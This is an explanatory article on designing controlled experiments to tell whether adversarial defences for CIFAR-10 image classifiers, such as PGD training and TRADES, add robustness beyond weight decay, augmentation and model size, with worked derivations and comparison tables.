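# Does an adversarial defence work, or do regularisation and model size? Designing controlled image-classification experiments

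## What adversarial robustness is and how it is measured on CIFAR-10

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to make it fail. For images, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice, and neural networks trained in the ordinary way have almost no resistance to it. Researchers have proposed many defences, most of which change the training procedure. By 2020 the literature had more than 3,000 papers, according to *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended networks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). The usual evidence for a new defence is a table showing that it keeps more of its accuracy under attack than an older method, called the baseline.

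Suppose such a table gives the new defence 54% and the baseline 52%, but the new defence used a network twice as wide and a stronger weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Wider networks tend to be more robust under any defence. Weight decay also matters. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that a slightly different value could lower accuracy under attack by more than seven points, and the 21 published methods whose settings it listed used three different values. The two-point gap may therefore come from the defence, the width, the weight decay or some mixture, and the defence itself could even be slightly harmful. A fair test needs a baseline that differs from the new method only in the defence. Building one is laborious because adversarial training has many settings and robustness is sensitive to several of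 them.

### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ that the classifier labels wrongly although the true label, y, has not changed. The threat model is the set of alterations δ that the attacker may use. On CIFAR-10 the attacker may usually change each of the image's 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels with three values each) by at most ε = 8/255, or eight levels up or down on the 0-to-255 scale. In symbols, the limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest absolute entry. The attacker also has full knowledge of the network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting).

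CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and lorries. One percentage point of accuracy on the full test set is therefore 100 images, and the imagined defence above had a lead of 200 images.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every permitted δ. Nobody can compute it for a network of useful size, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find errors that this one missed. Clean accuracy, the score on unaltered images, can be measured directly.

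Croce and colleagues maintain a list of downloadable models that includes an undefended standard network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Because the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, the true value must also be zero. A classifier that labelled every image "cat" would have a robust accuracy of 10%.

### How PGD finds a perturbation

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic attack, and it runs ordinary training in reverse. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. PGD leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard choice for both attack and defence. In its ℓ∞ form one step is

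δₖ₊₁ = clip( δₖ + α · sign( ∇L(f(x + δₖ), y) ), −ε, +ε )

where f is the network, L the loss, ∇ the gradient with respect to the perturbation, and α the step size. The attack starts from a random δ₀ inside the permitted range. At each step it computes, for every colour value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It keeps only the sign of that answer and moves every value by the same amount α in the harmful direction. The size of the gradient can be thrown away because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so no value has to share its allowance with another. The clip then pulls back anything that has moved further than ε (this is the "projection"), and implementations also keep the colours themselves within their valid range. A common setting is ten steps of 2/255, enough to carry a value from one edge of its range to the other.

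The measured score depends on the attack. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained had 56.1% accuracy against a single large step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty.

### Why comparisons need a fixed, strong attack

Whoever runs PGD must choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss. A researcher testing a new defence has little reason to search hard for the settings that break it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) removed these choices by introducing AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

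Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. One of these raises the cross-entropy loss. The other targets nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss is based on the gap between the network's scores for the true class and the target class, divided by the spread among the top scores. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

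The variety matters because any single attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 defence from 2019. Dividing all the network's output scores by a constant made PGD work again without changing any predictions. The network still classified 79.67% of the test images correctly under the self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. This is a case of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist.

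AutoAttack was run on 49 networks from published papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, and for 13 the difference was more than ten points. Large gaps still appear in newer work that reports both PGD and AutoAttack scores. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that the same method scores 51.31% against PGD with fifty steps and 42.43% against AutoAttack. A table that compares one method's PGD score with another's AutoAttack score therefore can't reliably show which method is more robust.

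Smaller departures from the protocol matter too. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a fixed quarter of the test images and only some of AutoAttack's components, and its scores were about half a point above the leaderboard's. This has little effect on comparisons within the paper, because every method was evaluated the same way, but the scores would be misleading in a table alongside results from the full protocol.

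Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is still only an upper bound on the true value. Two entries at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard use the same very large network, but one adds an operation called MeanSparse after training. Under AutoAttack, the network scores 73.71% without MeanSparse and 75.28% with it, an apparent gain of 1.57 points. Under a PGD variant adapted to work around MeanSparse, the score with it falls to 73.10%, lower than that of the network without it. AutoAttack therefore gave the wrong sign for the effect, even though both arms had the same weights and the comparison was close to ideal. A fixed attack makes scores comparable, but a defence that changes how gradients flow also needs an attack designed for it.

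### Training against the attack

The most successful defences train the network on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. For the inner maximum, the attacker finds the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss on an image. For the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep even this worst-case loss low. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs a few PGD steps (seven in the original CIFAR-10 experiments), then updates the weights on the perturbed images. This is PGD adversarial training, the usual baseline defence. It lowers clean accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training.

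Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed the best-known variant, TRADES. They started from the observation that a network can fail on an attacked image in two ways. Either it already had the clean image wrong, or it had the clean image right but the image lay so close to a decision boundary that the attack could push it across. TRADES gives each kind of failure its own term:

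minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D(f_θ(x), f_θ(x + δ)) ]

The term with L is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and it rewards correct labels. D measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, usually as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The label y does not appear in the term with D, so this term penalises any change in the prediction under attack, whether or not the prediction was right. The number β (1/λ in the original paper) sets the weight of the D term relative to the L term. On a small network, raising β from 1 to 5 lifted robust accuracy under PGD from 44.68% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%. Robust accuracy is therefore incomplete evidence without clean accuracy, since part of any gain may have come from accepting lower clean accuracy.

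### Other things that can differ between two runs

Regularisation is any constraint or penalty that limits how closely a network fits its training data. Weight decay, the most common kind, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks every weight a little at each update. Typical strengths in adversarial training are between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the images. The standard recipe on CIFAR-10 pads each image by four pixels, crops it back to size at a random position and flips it left to right half the time. Stronger recipes blank out patches or blend two images.

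Capacity is the range of functions that a network can fit. It can't be measured directly, so people use width, depth or the number of parameters as a stand-in. Much of the literature uses Wide ResNets, written WRN-d-w, where d is the number of layers and w multiplies the width of each layer. Doubling w roughly quadruples the number of parameters. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) lists 36 million parameters for WRN-28-10, 186 million for WRN-34-20 and 267 million for WRN-70-16. In its experiments, PGD adversarial training reached 50.80% robust accuracy on WRN-28-10 and 52.91% on WRN-34-20, so changing the network alone can produce the two-point difference in the imagined table.

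An arm of an experiment is one training configuration. A confound is a difference between two arms, other than the defence, that could explain the difference in their results. Two arms always differ in some way, such as the day they ran, but a difference is a confound only if it could explain the results. Weight decay and width are confounds because each can change robust accuracy by as much as the gains that papers report.

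### Why CIFAR-10, and what the choice limits

The most obvious reason to use CIFAR-10 is that its small images, at 32 × 32 pixels, keep the computation for adversarial training manageable. Ten-step PGD adds ten forward and backward passes through the network to every weight update, and Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 in about an hour and a half on 32 Google TPU cores, so they could train more than 150 robust models for one study, which few groups could do with full-sized photographs.

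The other reason to use CIFAR-10 is that many defended networks are already available for comparison. The model list from Croce and colleagues has 75 for the 8/255 threat model, each with its AutoAttack score, and anyone can download and check them. They are less suited to controlled experiments because each was trained with its own settings. The top entry, for example, used 300 million synthetic images. The leaderboard ranks networks by robustness and was never meant to identify which training or design choice made them robust.

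The choice also limits what the results mean. Pang and colleagues warn that their findings about training settings may not carry over to other datasets. The ℓ∞ limit covers only a small part of what an attacker could do. It leaves out rotations, colour shifts and stickers on road signs, and Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. A sensible ceiling for robust accuracy is also below 100%. In a small human study in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people scored only about 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered, because roughly one image in ten no longer fitted its original label. CIFAR-10 is still useful for comparing training methods under matched conditions, but a two-point gain there is weak evidence about the robustness of a self-driving car.

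### Two claims that need different baselines

If a paper claims that its defence gives robustness which ordinary training lacks, the right baseline is the same network trained without the defence but with the same regularisation, augmentation and data. This baseline is needed even though the standard network has 0.00% robust accuracy, because that figure comes from one network trained with one recipe, and only experiments can show whether stronger regularisation or augmentation would raise it.

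This baseline is also needed to measure how much clean accuracy is lost to a defence, but it is often missing. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the clean accuracy of 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with that of undefended ones. On average, the robust networks scored 12.01 points lower than the best undefended network on record, but 7.59 points lower than undefended networks of a matching architecture. More than a third of the larger gap therefore came from the choice of undefended network. The smaller figure is still rough, because only 41 of the 96 matches were exact and Bunzel took the undefended scores from published sources, which left weight decay, augmentation and training data unmatched.

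Most new papers also claim that their defence improves on PGD adversarial training. Testing this claim requires a baseline trained with PGD under the same settings as the new method and tuned with the same care. The lead of TRADES over PGD training, for example, depends heavily on which two networks one compares. An undefended network is useless as a baseline here, since nearly any defence beats its 0% accuracy under attack.

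| Networks compared | PGD training | TRADES | TRADES lead | Known differences besides the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each method's original network | 44.04% | 53.08% | +9.04 | 200 epochs against 76 |
| A later PGD network and the original TRADES network | 53.42% | 53.08% | −0.34 | WRN-34-20 against WRN-34-10; weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ against 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Both from one team, on WRN-28-10 | 50.80% | 51.91% | +1.11 | Small differences in how the score was chosen |

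The scores for the original networks are AutoAttack results from Croce and Hein. The later PGD network comes from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020). Its training was stopped early to avoid robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy when adversarial training runs too long, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained to the end. The first two rows also differ slightly in attack radius, because the TRADES network was attacked at 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. The last row is from Gowal and colleagues, who used a slightly different mixture of strong attacks that agrees with AutoAttack to within a tenth of a point on networks where both scores exist. Their PGD figure is a mean over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.23, while their protocol for other settings kept the better of two runs, which might raise the TRADES score by a tenth of a point.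 The TRADES lead of about one point looks real, but it is about an eighth of what the original networks would suggest.

Current papers often claim improvements by small margins. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a new method for low-compute adversarial training reaches 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points over four runs, and beats the strongest earlier method of its kind by 0.46 points. The team followed a shared benchmark protocol and took the earlier methods' scores from that benchmark instead of retraining them. The 0.46-point margin is therefore good evidence for the new method only if the two set-ups match very closely in weight decay, stopping time and the attack.

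## When a defence is itself a form of regularisation

Some defences are themselves regularisers, so asking whether a gain came from the defence or from regularisation assumes a distinction that often holds, but not always. For example, in logistic regression, a simple linear classifier for two classes, adversarial training on worst-case inputs is the same as training on clean inputs with a penalty on the size of the weights.

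### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

Logistic regression computes a score w·x + b, with one weight per input value. It predicts class +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. For an input whose true class is y, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence in the right answer. Training lowers the average of log(1 + exp(−margin)), a loss that always falls as the margin rises.

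An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the margin by y(w·δ), a sum with one term, y·wᵢ·δᵢ, for each input value. The ℓ∞ limit lets every δᵢ range from −ε to +ε whatever the others do, so the attacker can minimise the terms one by one. The lowest possible value of a term is −ε|wᵢ|, at δᵢ = −εy·sign(wᵢ). Adding up the terms gives

worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The result is exact. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this penalty alongside the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. On a linear model that single step already finds the worst perturbation, so PGD would add nothing.

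If w = (2, −1, 0.5), ε = 0.25 and an input with y = +1 has a margin of 1.2, the attacker lowers the first and third input values by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25. The changes to the first, second and third values reduce the margin by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, to 1.2 − 0.875 = 0.325. The prediction is still right, but the loss rises from 0.26 to 0.54, and the label would flip if ε were above 1.2/3.5, or about 0.34. With thousands of input values instead of three, ‖w‖₁ can be large even when every weight is small. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this the main reason changes too small to see can fool a classifier.

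### A penalty inside the loss and a penalty outside it

The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like ℓ1 weight decay, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares. The difference is where the penalty sits. With m for the clean margin, the two training losses are

adversarial training: log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

ℓ1 weight decay: log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁

Weight decay pushes ‖w‖₁ down with the same force, λ, on every example. In adversarial training, the force is ε times the probability that the model gives to the wrong class under attack. In the worked example, this is 0.25 × 0.42, or about 0.10. The force is 0.248, almost the full ε, for an input the model gets badly wrong, with a clean margin of −4, and only 0.0015 for an easy input with a margin of 6.

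Adversarial training and ℓ1 weight decay behave alike, with the decay coefficient λ equal to the perturbation size ε, while the model gets most attacked inputs badly wrong. They diverge once the margins are large, because the adversarial penalty then shrinks and weight decay continues. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore called weight decay the more pessimistic of the two. They thought the mismatch would be greater in deep networks with many classes, where a single perturbation can't be the worst case for every class at once. Their results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, fit this. Adversarial training at ε = 0.25 worked well on a small neural network, but ℓ1 decay of just 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at over 5% training error, and smaller values brought no benefit. A fair weight-decay baseline therefore needs its own tuned λ, since copying ε across would make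 the baseline fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

Linear regression shows a second way in which adversarial training can differ from ordinary regularisation. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) showed that the worst-case squared error on an example is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)². On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, adversarial training gave almost the same weights as the lasso, which is linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty. But when there are more weights than examples, a linear model can fit its training data exactly in many ways. For every ε below a certain threshold, adversarial training picks the exact fit with the smallest ‖w‖₁, whereas the lasso approaches that solution only as its penalty goes to zero. Below the threshold, adversarial training only chooses among perfect fits and doesn't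 limit how closely the model fits the training data, so calling it regularisation stretches the usual meaning of the term. Large neural networks also usually have more weights than training images, but the theorem is about linear regression and may not apply to them.

Regularisation can also be a form of defence. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) collects results from robust optimisation, the study of solutions that hold up under the worst data in a permitted set. These results show that several familiar regularised methods, including a version of the lasso, solve robust optimisation problems that have no explicit penalty. In the lasso version, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, the imagined attacker has a fixed budget for each variable across the whole training set, whereas in adversarial training the budget is per example. Even when a generic regulariser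 is a defence, it may not defend against the attacker in the threat model.

### Scaling the loss or shifting the data

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, explained the difference geometrically and concluded that weight decay is the sounder tool. They split the margin into two factors, the length of the weight vector and the input's distance from the decision boundary. For the ℓ∞ attack in the worked example, the length is ‖w‖₁ = 3.5 and the distance is 1.2/3.5 = 0.343. Adversarial training subtracts ε from the distance before multiplying, (0.343 − 0.25) × 3.5 = 0.325, so it shifts every example towards the wrong side of the boundary. Weight decay instead changes the length, which scales the distances in the loss.

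Scaling the weights and b does not by itself make a model more robust. Halving them drops the margin to 0.6 but leaves the distance at 0.343, so the same ε still flips the label. Weight decay can help only by changing where training puts the boundary. With large weights, an example well on the right side has almost no loss, so the few examples near the boundary decide the boundary's direction. With small weights, every example still has some loss, and the boundary settles roughly midway between the average images of the two classes. Shifting fails when ε is larger than most examples' distance from the boundary, because the shift then puts nearly all the data on the wrong side and training breaks down. Galloway and colleagues saw this happen on MNIST at ε = 0.5.

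Their first test used logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST, under FGSM at ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation within ε for this model, so a weak attack can't have inflated any of the scores.

| Training | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from the 2014 paper | 1.6% | 99% |
| Start from class averages, then ℓ2 decay | 4% | 59% |
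| Random start, ℓ2 decay | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, ℓ1 decay | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM adversarial training | about 4% | about 29% |

The headline result was the fall from 99% to 59%. But that run began from special weights, the average 3 minus the average 7, which alone had already cut the error by 39 points. The 40-point gain is therefore poor evidence for weight decay, although Galloway and colleagues note that long training with ℓ2 decay ends up at similar weights. The runs from a random start are better evidence, and they show that weight decay can help a great deal. Still, a model that answered "7" to everything would have an error of about 50% under any attack, so the ℓ2 runs are not robust in any useful sense. ℓ1 decay did better than ℓ2, as expected from the derivation, since ‖w‖₁ is the quantity an ℓ∞ attacker exploits. Adversarial training did best at the same clean error.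 A much stronger ℓ1 penalty cut the error under attack to 25%, but Galloway and colleagues reported no clean error for that model and doubted that it was robust.

Their case for weight decay rests mostly on other attacks. When an attacker set a few well-chosen pixels to full brightness, the FGSM-trained model's accuracy fell to zero after about twenty pixels, while the model with ℓ2 decay stayed reasonably accurate under both this attack and FGSM. This is a fair warning about training for one threat model, but it doesn't show that weight decay is the better defence within the threat model that adversarial training was meant for.

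The CIFAR-10 comparison is harder to interpret. It set a four-layer network with ℓ2 decay of 10⁻³ against the PGD-trained Wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues, which has about 250 times as many parameters. The attack was PGD with twenty steps of 2/255. The Wide ResNet was more accurate at the standard limit of 8/255, and the small network overtook it only beyond 40/255. Two things undermine that crossover. Twenty steps of 2/255 can move a colour value by at most 40/255, so at larger limits the attack cannot move a value from its original setting all the way to the limit. Accuracy at those limits was also low. The same small network without decay had already fallen to around 15% at 16/255, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

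A larger problem with the design is that both networks had the defence, because the small one also had PGD training from epoch 50 onwards, according to the training description. The networks differed in size, depth, optimiser, weight decay, label smoothing (which softens the training labels) and when adversarial training began, so the comparison didn't test weight decay against adversarial training. The same paper has a better-controlled comparison between the small network with and without weight decay, both PGD-trained. Weight decay usually raised accuracy by three to six points at radii below 16/255 and lowered it beyond that.

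A test with randomly swapped pixels also gives some evidence against the idea that adversarial training makes other weaknesses worse. With 26% of the pixels swapped, the small network had 63.1% accuracy, the PGD-trained Wide ResNet 31.7%, and the Wide ResNet without PGD training 15.4%. PGD training appears to have helped against this perturbation, which none of the networks had been trained on.

Galloway and colleagues were right that earlier work had dismissed weight decay after very little testing, and that a baseline without weight decay can make a defence look better than it is. But their evidence doesn't show that weight decay can replace adversarial training at a perturbation size of 8/255.

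### From weights to input gradients

In a deep network no fixed set of weights multiplies the input, so the penalty on ‖w‖₁ has no direct equivalent. But a smooth function looks linear from close up, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input can stand in for the weights. For a small perturbation,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ

The attacker again picks the sign of each δᵢ to match the gradient, which gives

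max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

Minimising the right-hand side requires only a penalty on the size of the input gradient, not an attack. The idea is older than the study of adversarial examples. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace it to a 1992 method called double backpropagation, which penalised the squared gradient so that small changes in the input would have little effect on the output. The method gets its name because training differentiates the loss with respect to the input, then differentiates the resulting penalty with respect to the weights.

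On the logistic example, the approximation predicts a loss under attack of 0.47, while the exact value is 0.54. The linear estimate is too low because the margin falls linearly with ε but the loss curves upwards as the margin falls. For small ε the error is negligible. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images is, to first order, the same as adding a gradient penalty of weight ε/2. They then trained many copies of one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, single-step adversarial examples or seven-step PGD, at a range of strengths. All of these methods gave nearly the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability. But they measured vulnerability with an attack that changed each colour value by only 0.5%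 of its range, or about 1.3/255, which is less than a sixth of the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

Two studies that trained both kinds of model show that the gap appears at larger radii. The CIFAR-10 rows below come from Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, who counted an image as robust only if all four attacks they used failed on it. The ImageNet rows are AutoAttack scores from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, who used full-sized photographs in a thousand classes.

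| Dataset and radius | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.53% | 83.20% | 1.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.31% | 53.98% | 12.67 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 72.04% | 72.46% | 0.42 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 66.20% | 67.38% | 1.18 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 51.58% | 56.12% | 4.54 |

The CIFAR-10 gap at 8/255 is probably not all due to the method. Finlay and Oberman tried only two penalty strengths, and the stronger one gave a clean error of 9.02%, compared with 16.33% for adversarial training. A heavier penalty might have increased robustness while lowering clean accuracy. They also tested on 1,000 images, so each score is uncertain by a few points. The ImageNet comparison is better controlled. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the same architecture, starting checkpoint and training recipe for both methods, and the clean accuracies were within 0.6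 points of each other. However, they trained the adversarial model only for 4/255, so a model trained for a smaller radius might have had a bigger lead in the first two ImageNet rows.

Curvature is one reason for the failure at larger ε. Finlay and Oberman bound the loss under attack by L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ + ω(ε), where ω(ε) is the largest error the linear approximation can make within the radius. A penalty that shrinks the gradient at the image itself may leave ω(ε) large. This is a particular risk in networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The output of such a network is made of linear pieces joined at kinks, so the gradient can be tiny at an image and large just beyond the nearest kink. PGD may then have no useful gradient to follow, which is gradient masking again. A network can also lower its gradients by shrinking all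 its outputs, which doesn't change its predictions or make them more robust. A small gradient is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless a strong attack, preferably with a gradient-free component, also fails.

The kinks also interfere with training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ReLUs and again with GELU, a smooth alternative, and changed nothing else. Under the gradient penalty, robust accuracy was 6.82% with ReLU and 30.00% with GELU. Under adversarial training, it was 31.60% and 32.64%. Adversarial training therefore led by almost 25 points on ReLU networks but by less than three on GELU networks. Someone who ran only the ReLU version could easily have concluded that gradient penalties don't work, which is what earlier researchers had mostly concluded.

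### Adversarial training as augmentation

Adversarial training is also a kind of data augmentation, with worst-case copies of the images. Unlike crops and flips, which imitate variation that the test set will contain, these copies are very unlikely to occur by chance. Training has to keep generating new ones because the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues described the method as a search for hard examples among all the noisy versions of an image. The search mattered in their MNIST experiments, where adversarial training cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it above 86%.

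Adversarial training, like other data augmentation, can improve accuracy on clean images. Shaham and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on single-step adversarial examples and saw clean accuracy rise from 90.79% to 91.36%, about the gain a mild regulariser might give. Mądry and colleagues used PGD training at 8/255, and clean accuracy fell. The strength of the perturbations most likely explains the difference, though the two experiments also used different networks. Whether adversarial training acts as a regulariser, in the everyday sense of improving accuracy on clean test data, seems to depend on how strong the perturbations are.

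The MNIST work by Goodfellow and colleagues is also an early example of how confounds make these effects hard to separate. Their best clean error, 0.782%, came from an adversarially trained network with 1,600 units per layer and a new stopping rule. The original network, without adversarial training, had 240 units and an error of 0.94%. Comparing only these two results suggests that adversarial training reduced the error by 0.16 percentage points. But without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%, so the reduction at matched size was 0.36 points, more than twice as large. Leaving out a control can therefore hide part of a defence's effect as well as inflate it.

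### The question an experiment can answer

Whether adversarial training is "really" a defence or "really" regularisation is partly a matter of definition, and no experiment will settle it. A more useful question is whether the defence adds robustness beyond what generic interventions achieve at the same cost. In symbols,

added robustness = max over g of R(defence, g) − max over g of R(baseline, g)

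where R is robust accuracy under one fixed threat model and attack, and g is a setting of the generic interventions: weight decay, augmentation, stopping time, weight averaging, training data and network size. The baseline is ordinary training or PGD training, depending on the claim. Each arm gets its own best g, chosen on images outside the test set, because the setting that suits one may cripple the other. The ℓ1 coefficient of 0.0025 that stalled training on MNIST is a small example of how easily that can happen.

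"Generic" here means that the intervention's form doesn't depend on the attack. Weight decay is generic because it shrinks weights whatever the threat model is. An input-gradient penalty with weight ε on the ℓ1 norm is designed for an ℓ∞ attacker of a given strength, so it counts as a defence even though it is also a regulariser. Some cases are borderline, such as ℓ1 weight decay chosen because the attack is ℓ∞. The experimenter should classify these before seeing any results.

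Comparisons should match computation and limit the loss of clean accuracy, because a method can gain robustness by using more computation or by giving up clean accuracy. In the ImageNet comparison, the gradient penalty took 1.85 seconds per batch and adversarial training took 2.94. With equal computation, the penalty could have had about 59% more updates or a larger network, and nobody knows how much of the 4.54-point gap would have remained.

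The 3-versus-7 experiment comes close to answering the question for one small model. At a clean error of about 4%, the adversarially trained model's error under attack was 14 percentage points lower than that of the best weight-decay model whose clean error is known. This gap is probably an overestimate of the added robustness, because Galloway and colleagues reported only a few decay strengths. A finer search over ℓ1 decay, recording the clean error each time, would take little compute on a model this small and could shrink the gap considerably.

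## Testing regularised and augmented models that have no defence

The most direct way to test whether weight decay or augmentation could produce a defence's robustness is to train networks with those settings and no adversarial examples. According to *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019), 80,000 updates of seven-step PGD training take about as long as 640,000 ordinary updates, so a group can train about eight undefended networks in the time it takes to train one defended network.

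| Arm | What training includes | Explanation that the arm tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Standard crops and flips only | The architecture is already robust, or the attack is too weak |
| Regularised | Tuned weight decay, label smoothing and mixup | Limiting how closely the network fits its data is enough |
| Augmented | A strong augmentation recipe | More varied images are enough |
| Noise | Random perturbations of size ε | Perturbations of that size are enough, whatever their direction |

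Label smoothing moves some of the label's weight from the true class to the others. At a strength of 0.2, an image of a cat is labelled 82% cat and 2% each of the other nine classes. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and averages their labels in the same proportion. All four arms should use the defended arm's network architecture and be tested with the same attack.

### Why a score of zero is conclusive

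Fischer and Alemi (2020) report the clearest result on strong augmentation in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*. They trained a WRN-28-10 with AutoAugment, a set of image distortions chosen by an automatic search. Its clean accuracy was 97.3%, about ten points above that of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but its accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255 was 0%.

Twenty steps of PGD is a weak test by current standards, but it is enough here because a stronger attack could not have raised the accuracy above zero. A control arm that keeps 50% accuracy under the same attack is much harder to interpret, and most false reports of robustness in undefended networks have come from scores like that.

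The plain arm also checks the attack. An undefended CIFAR-10 network should have almost no accuracy at 8/255, so if it keeps 15%, the most likely cause is a fault in the attack's code or settings. Fischer and Alemi's plain network, which had no batch normalisation (layers that rescale the signals inside a network), kept 8% accuracy under their ℓ∞ attack. It kept 66% under an ℓ2 attack, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, while the PGD-trained network kept only 45.7%. They concluded that adversarial training had failed to generalise to a new threat model. That may be right, but the plain network would also score 20 points higher if the ℓ2 attack was failing on it. A gradient-free attack could have helped distinguish these explanations.

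If every weight decay scores 0% at 8/255, the experimenter can't choose the best one by robust accuracy at that radius. A sensible solution is to tune the undefended arms at a smaller radius, such as 1/255, where their scores still differ, and then report their accuracy at several radii up to 8/255.

### Random noise as a placebo

A model trained on random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations serves as a placebo control. Adversarial training is supposed to work because each perturbation points in a harmful direction, and random noise matches the perturbation's size without being aimed in that direction. If the noise-trained model did as well as the defended one, the compute-intensive search for the worst perturbation would be unnecessary.

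In their MNIST experiments at ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, a drop of 71.5 percentage points. They also trained two control networks with random noise. One control added either +ε or −ε to each pixel at random, and the other drew each pixel's change uniformly from the range between. Their errors under FGSM were 86.2% and 90.4%, so the better control cut the error by only 3.2 points. The noise-trained networks' average confidence in their wrong predictions was above 97%.

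The 17.9% error rate is probably too low, because it was measured with the same single-step attack used in training, and Shafahi and colleagues note that a simple two-stage attack can break networks trained this way. The finding that the placebos failed is more secure, because a stronger attack could only have raised their error rates.

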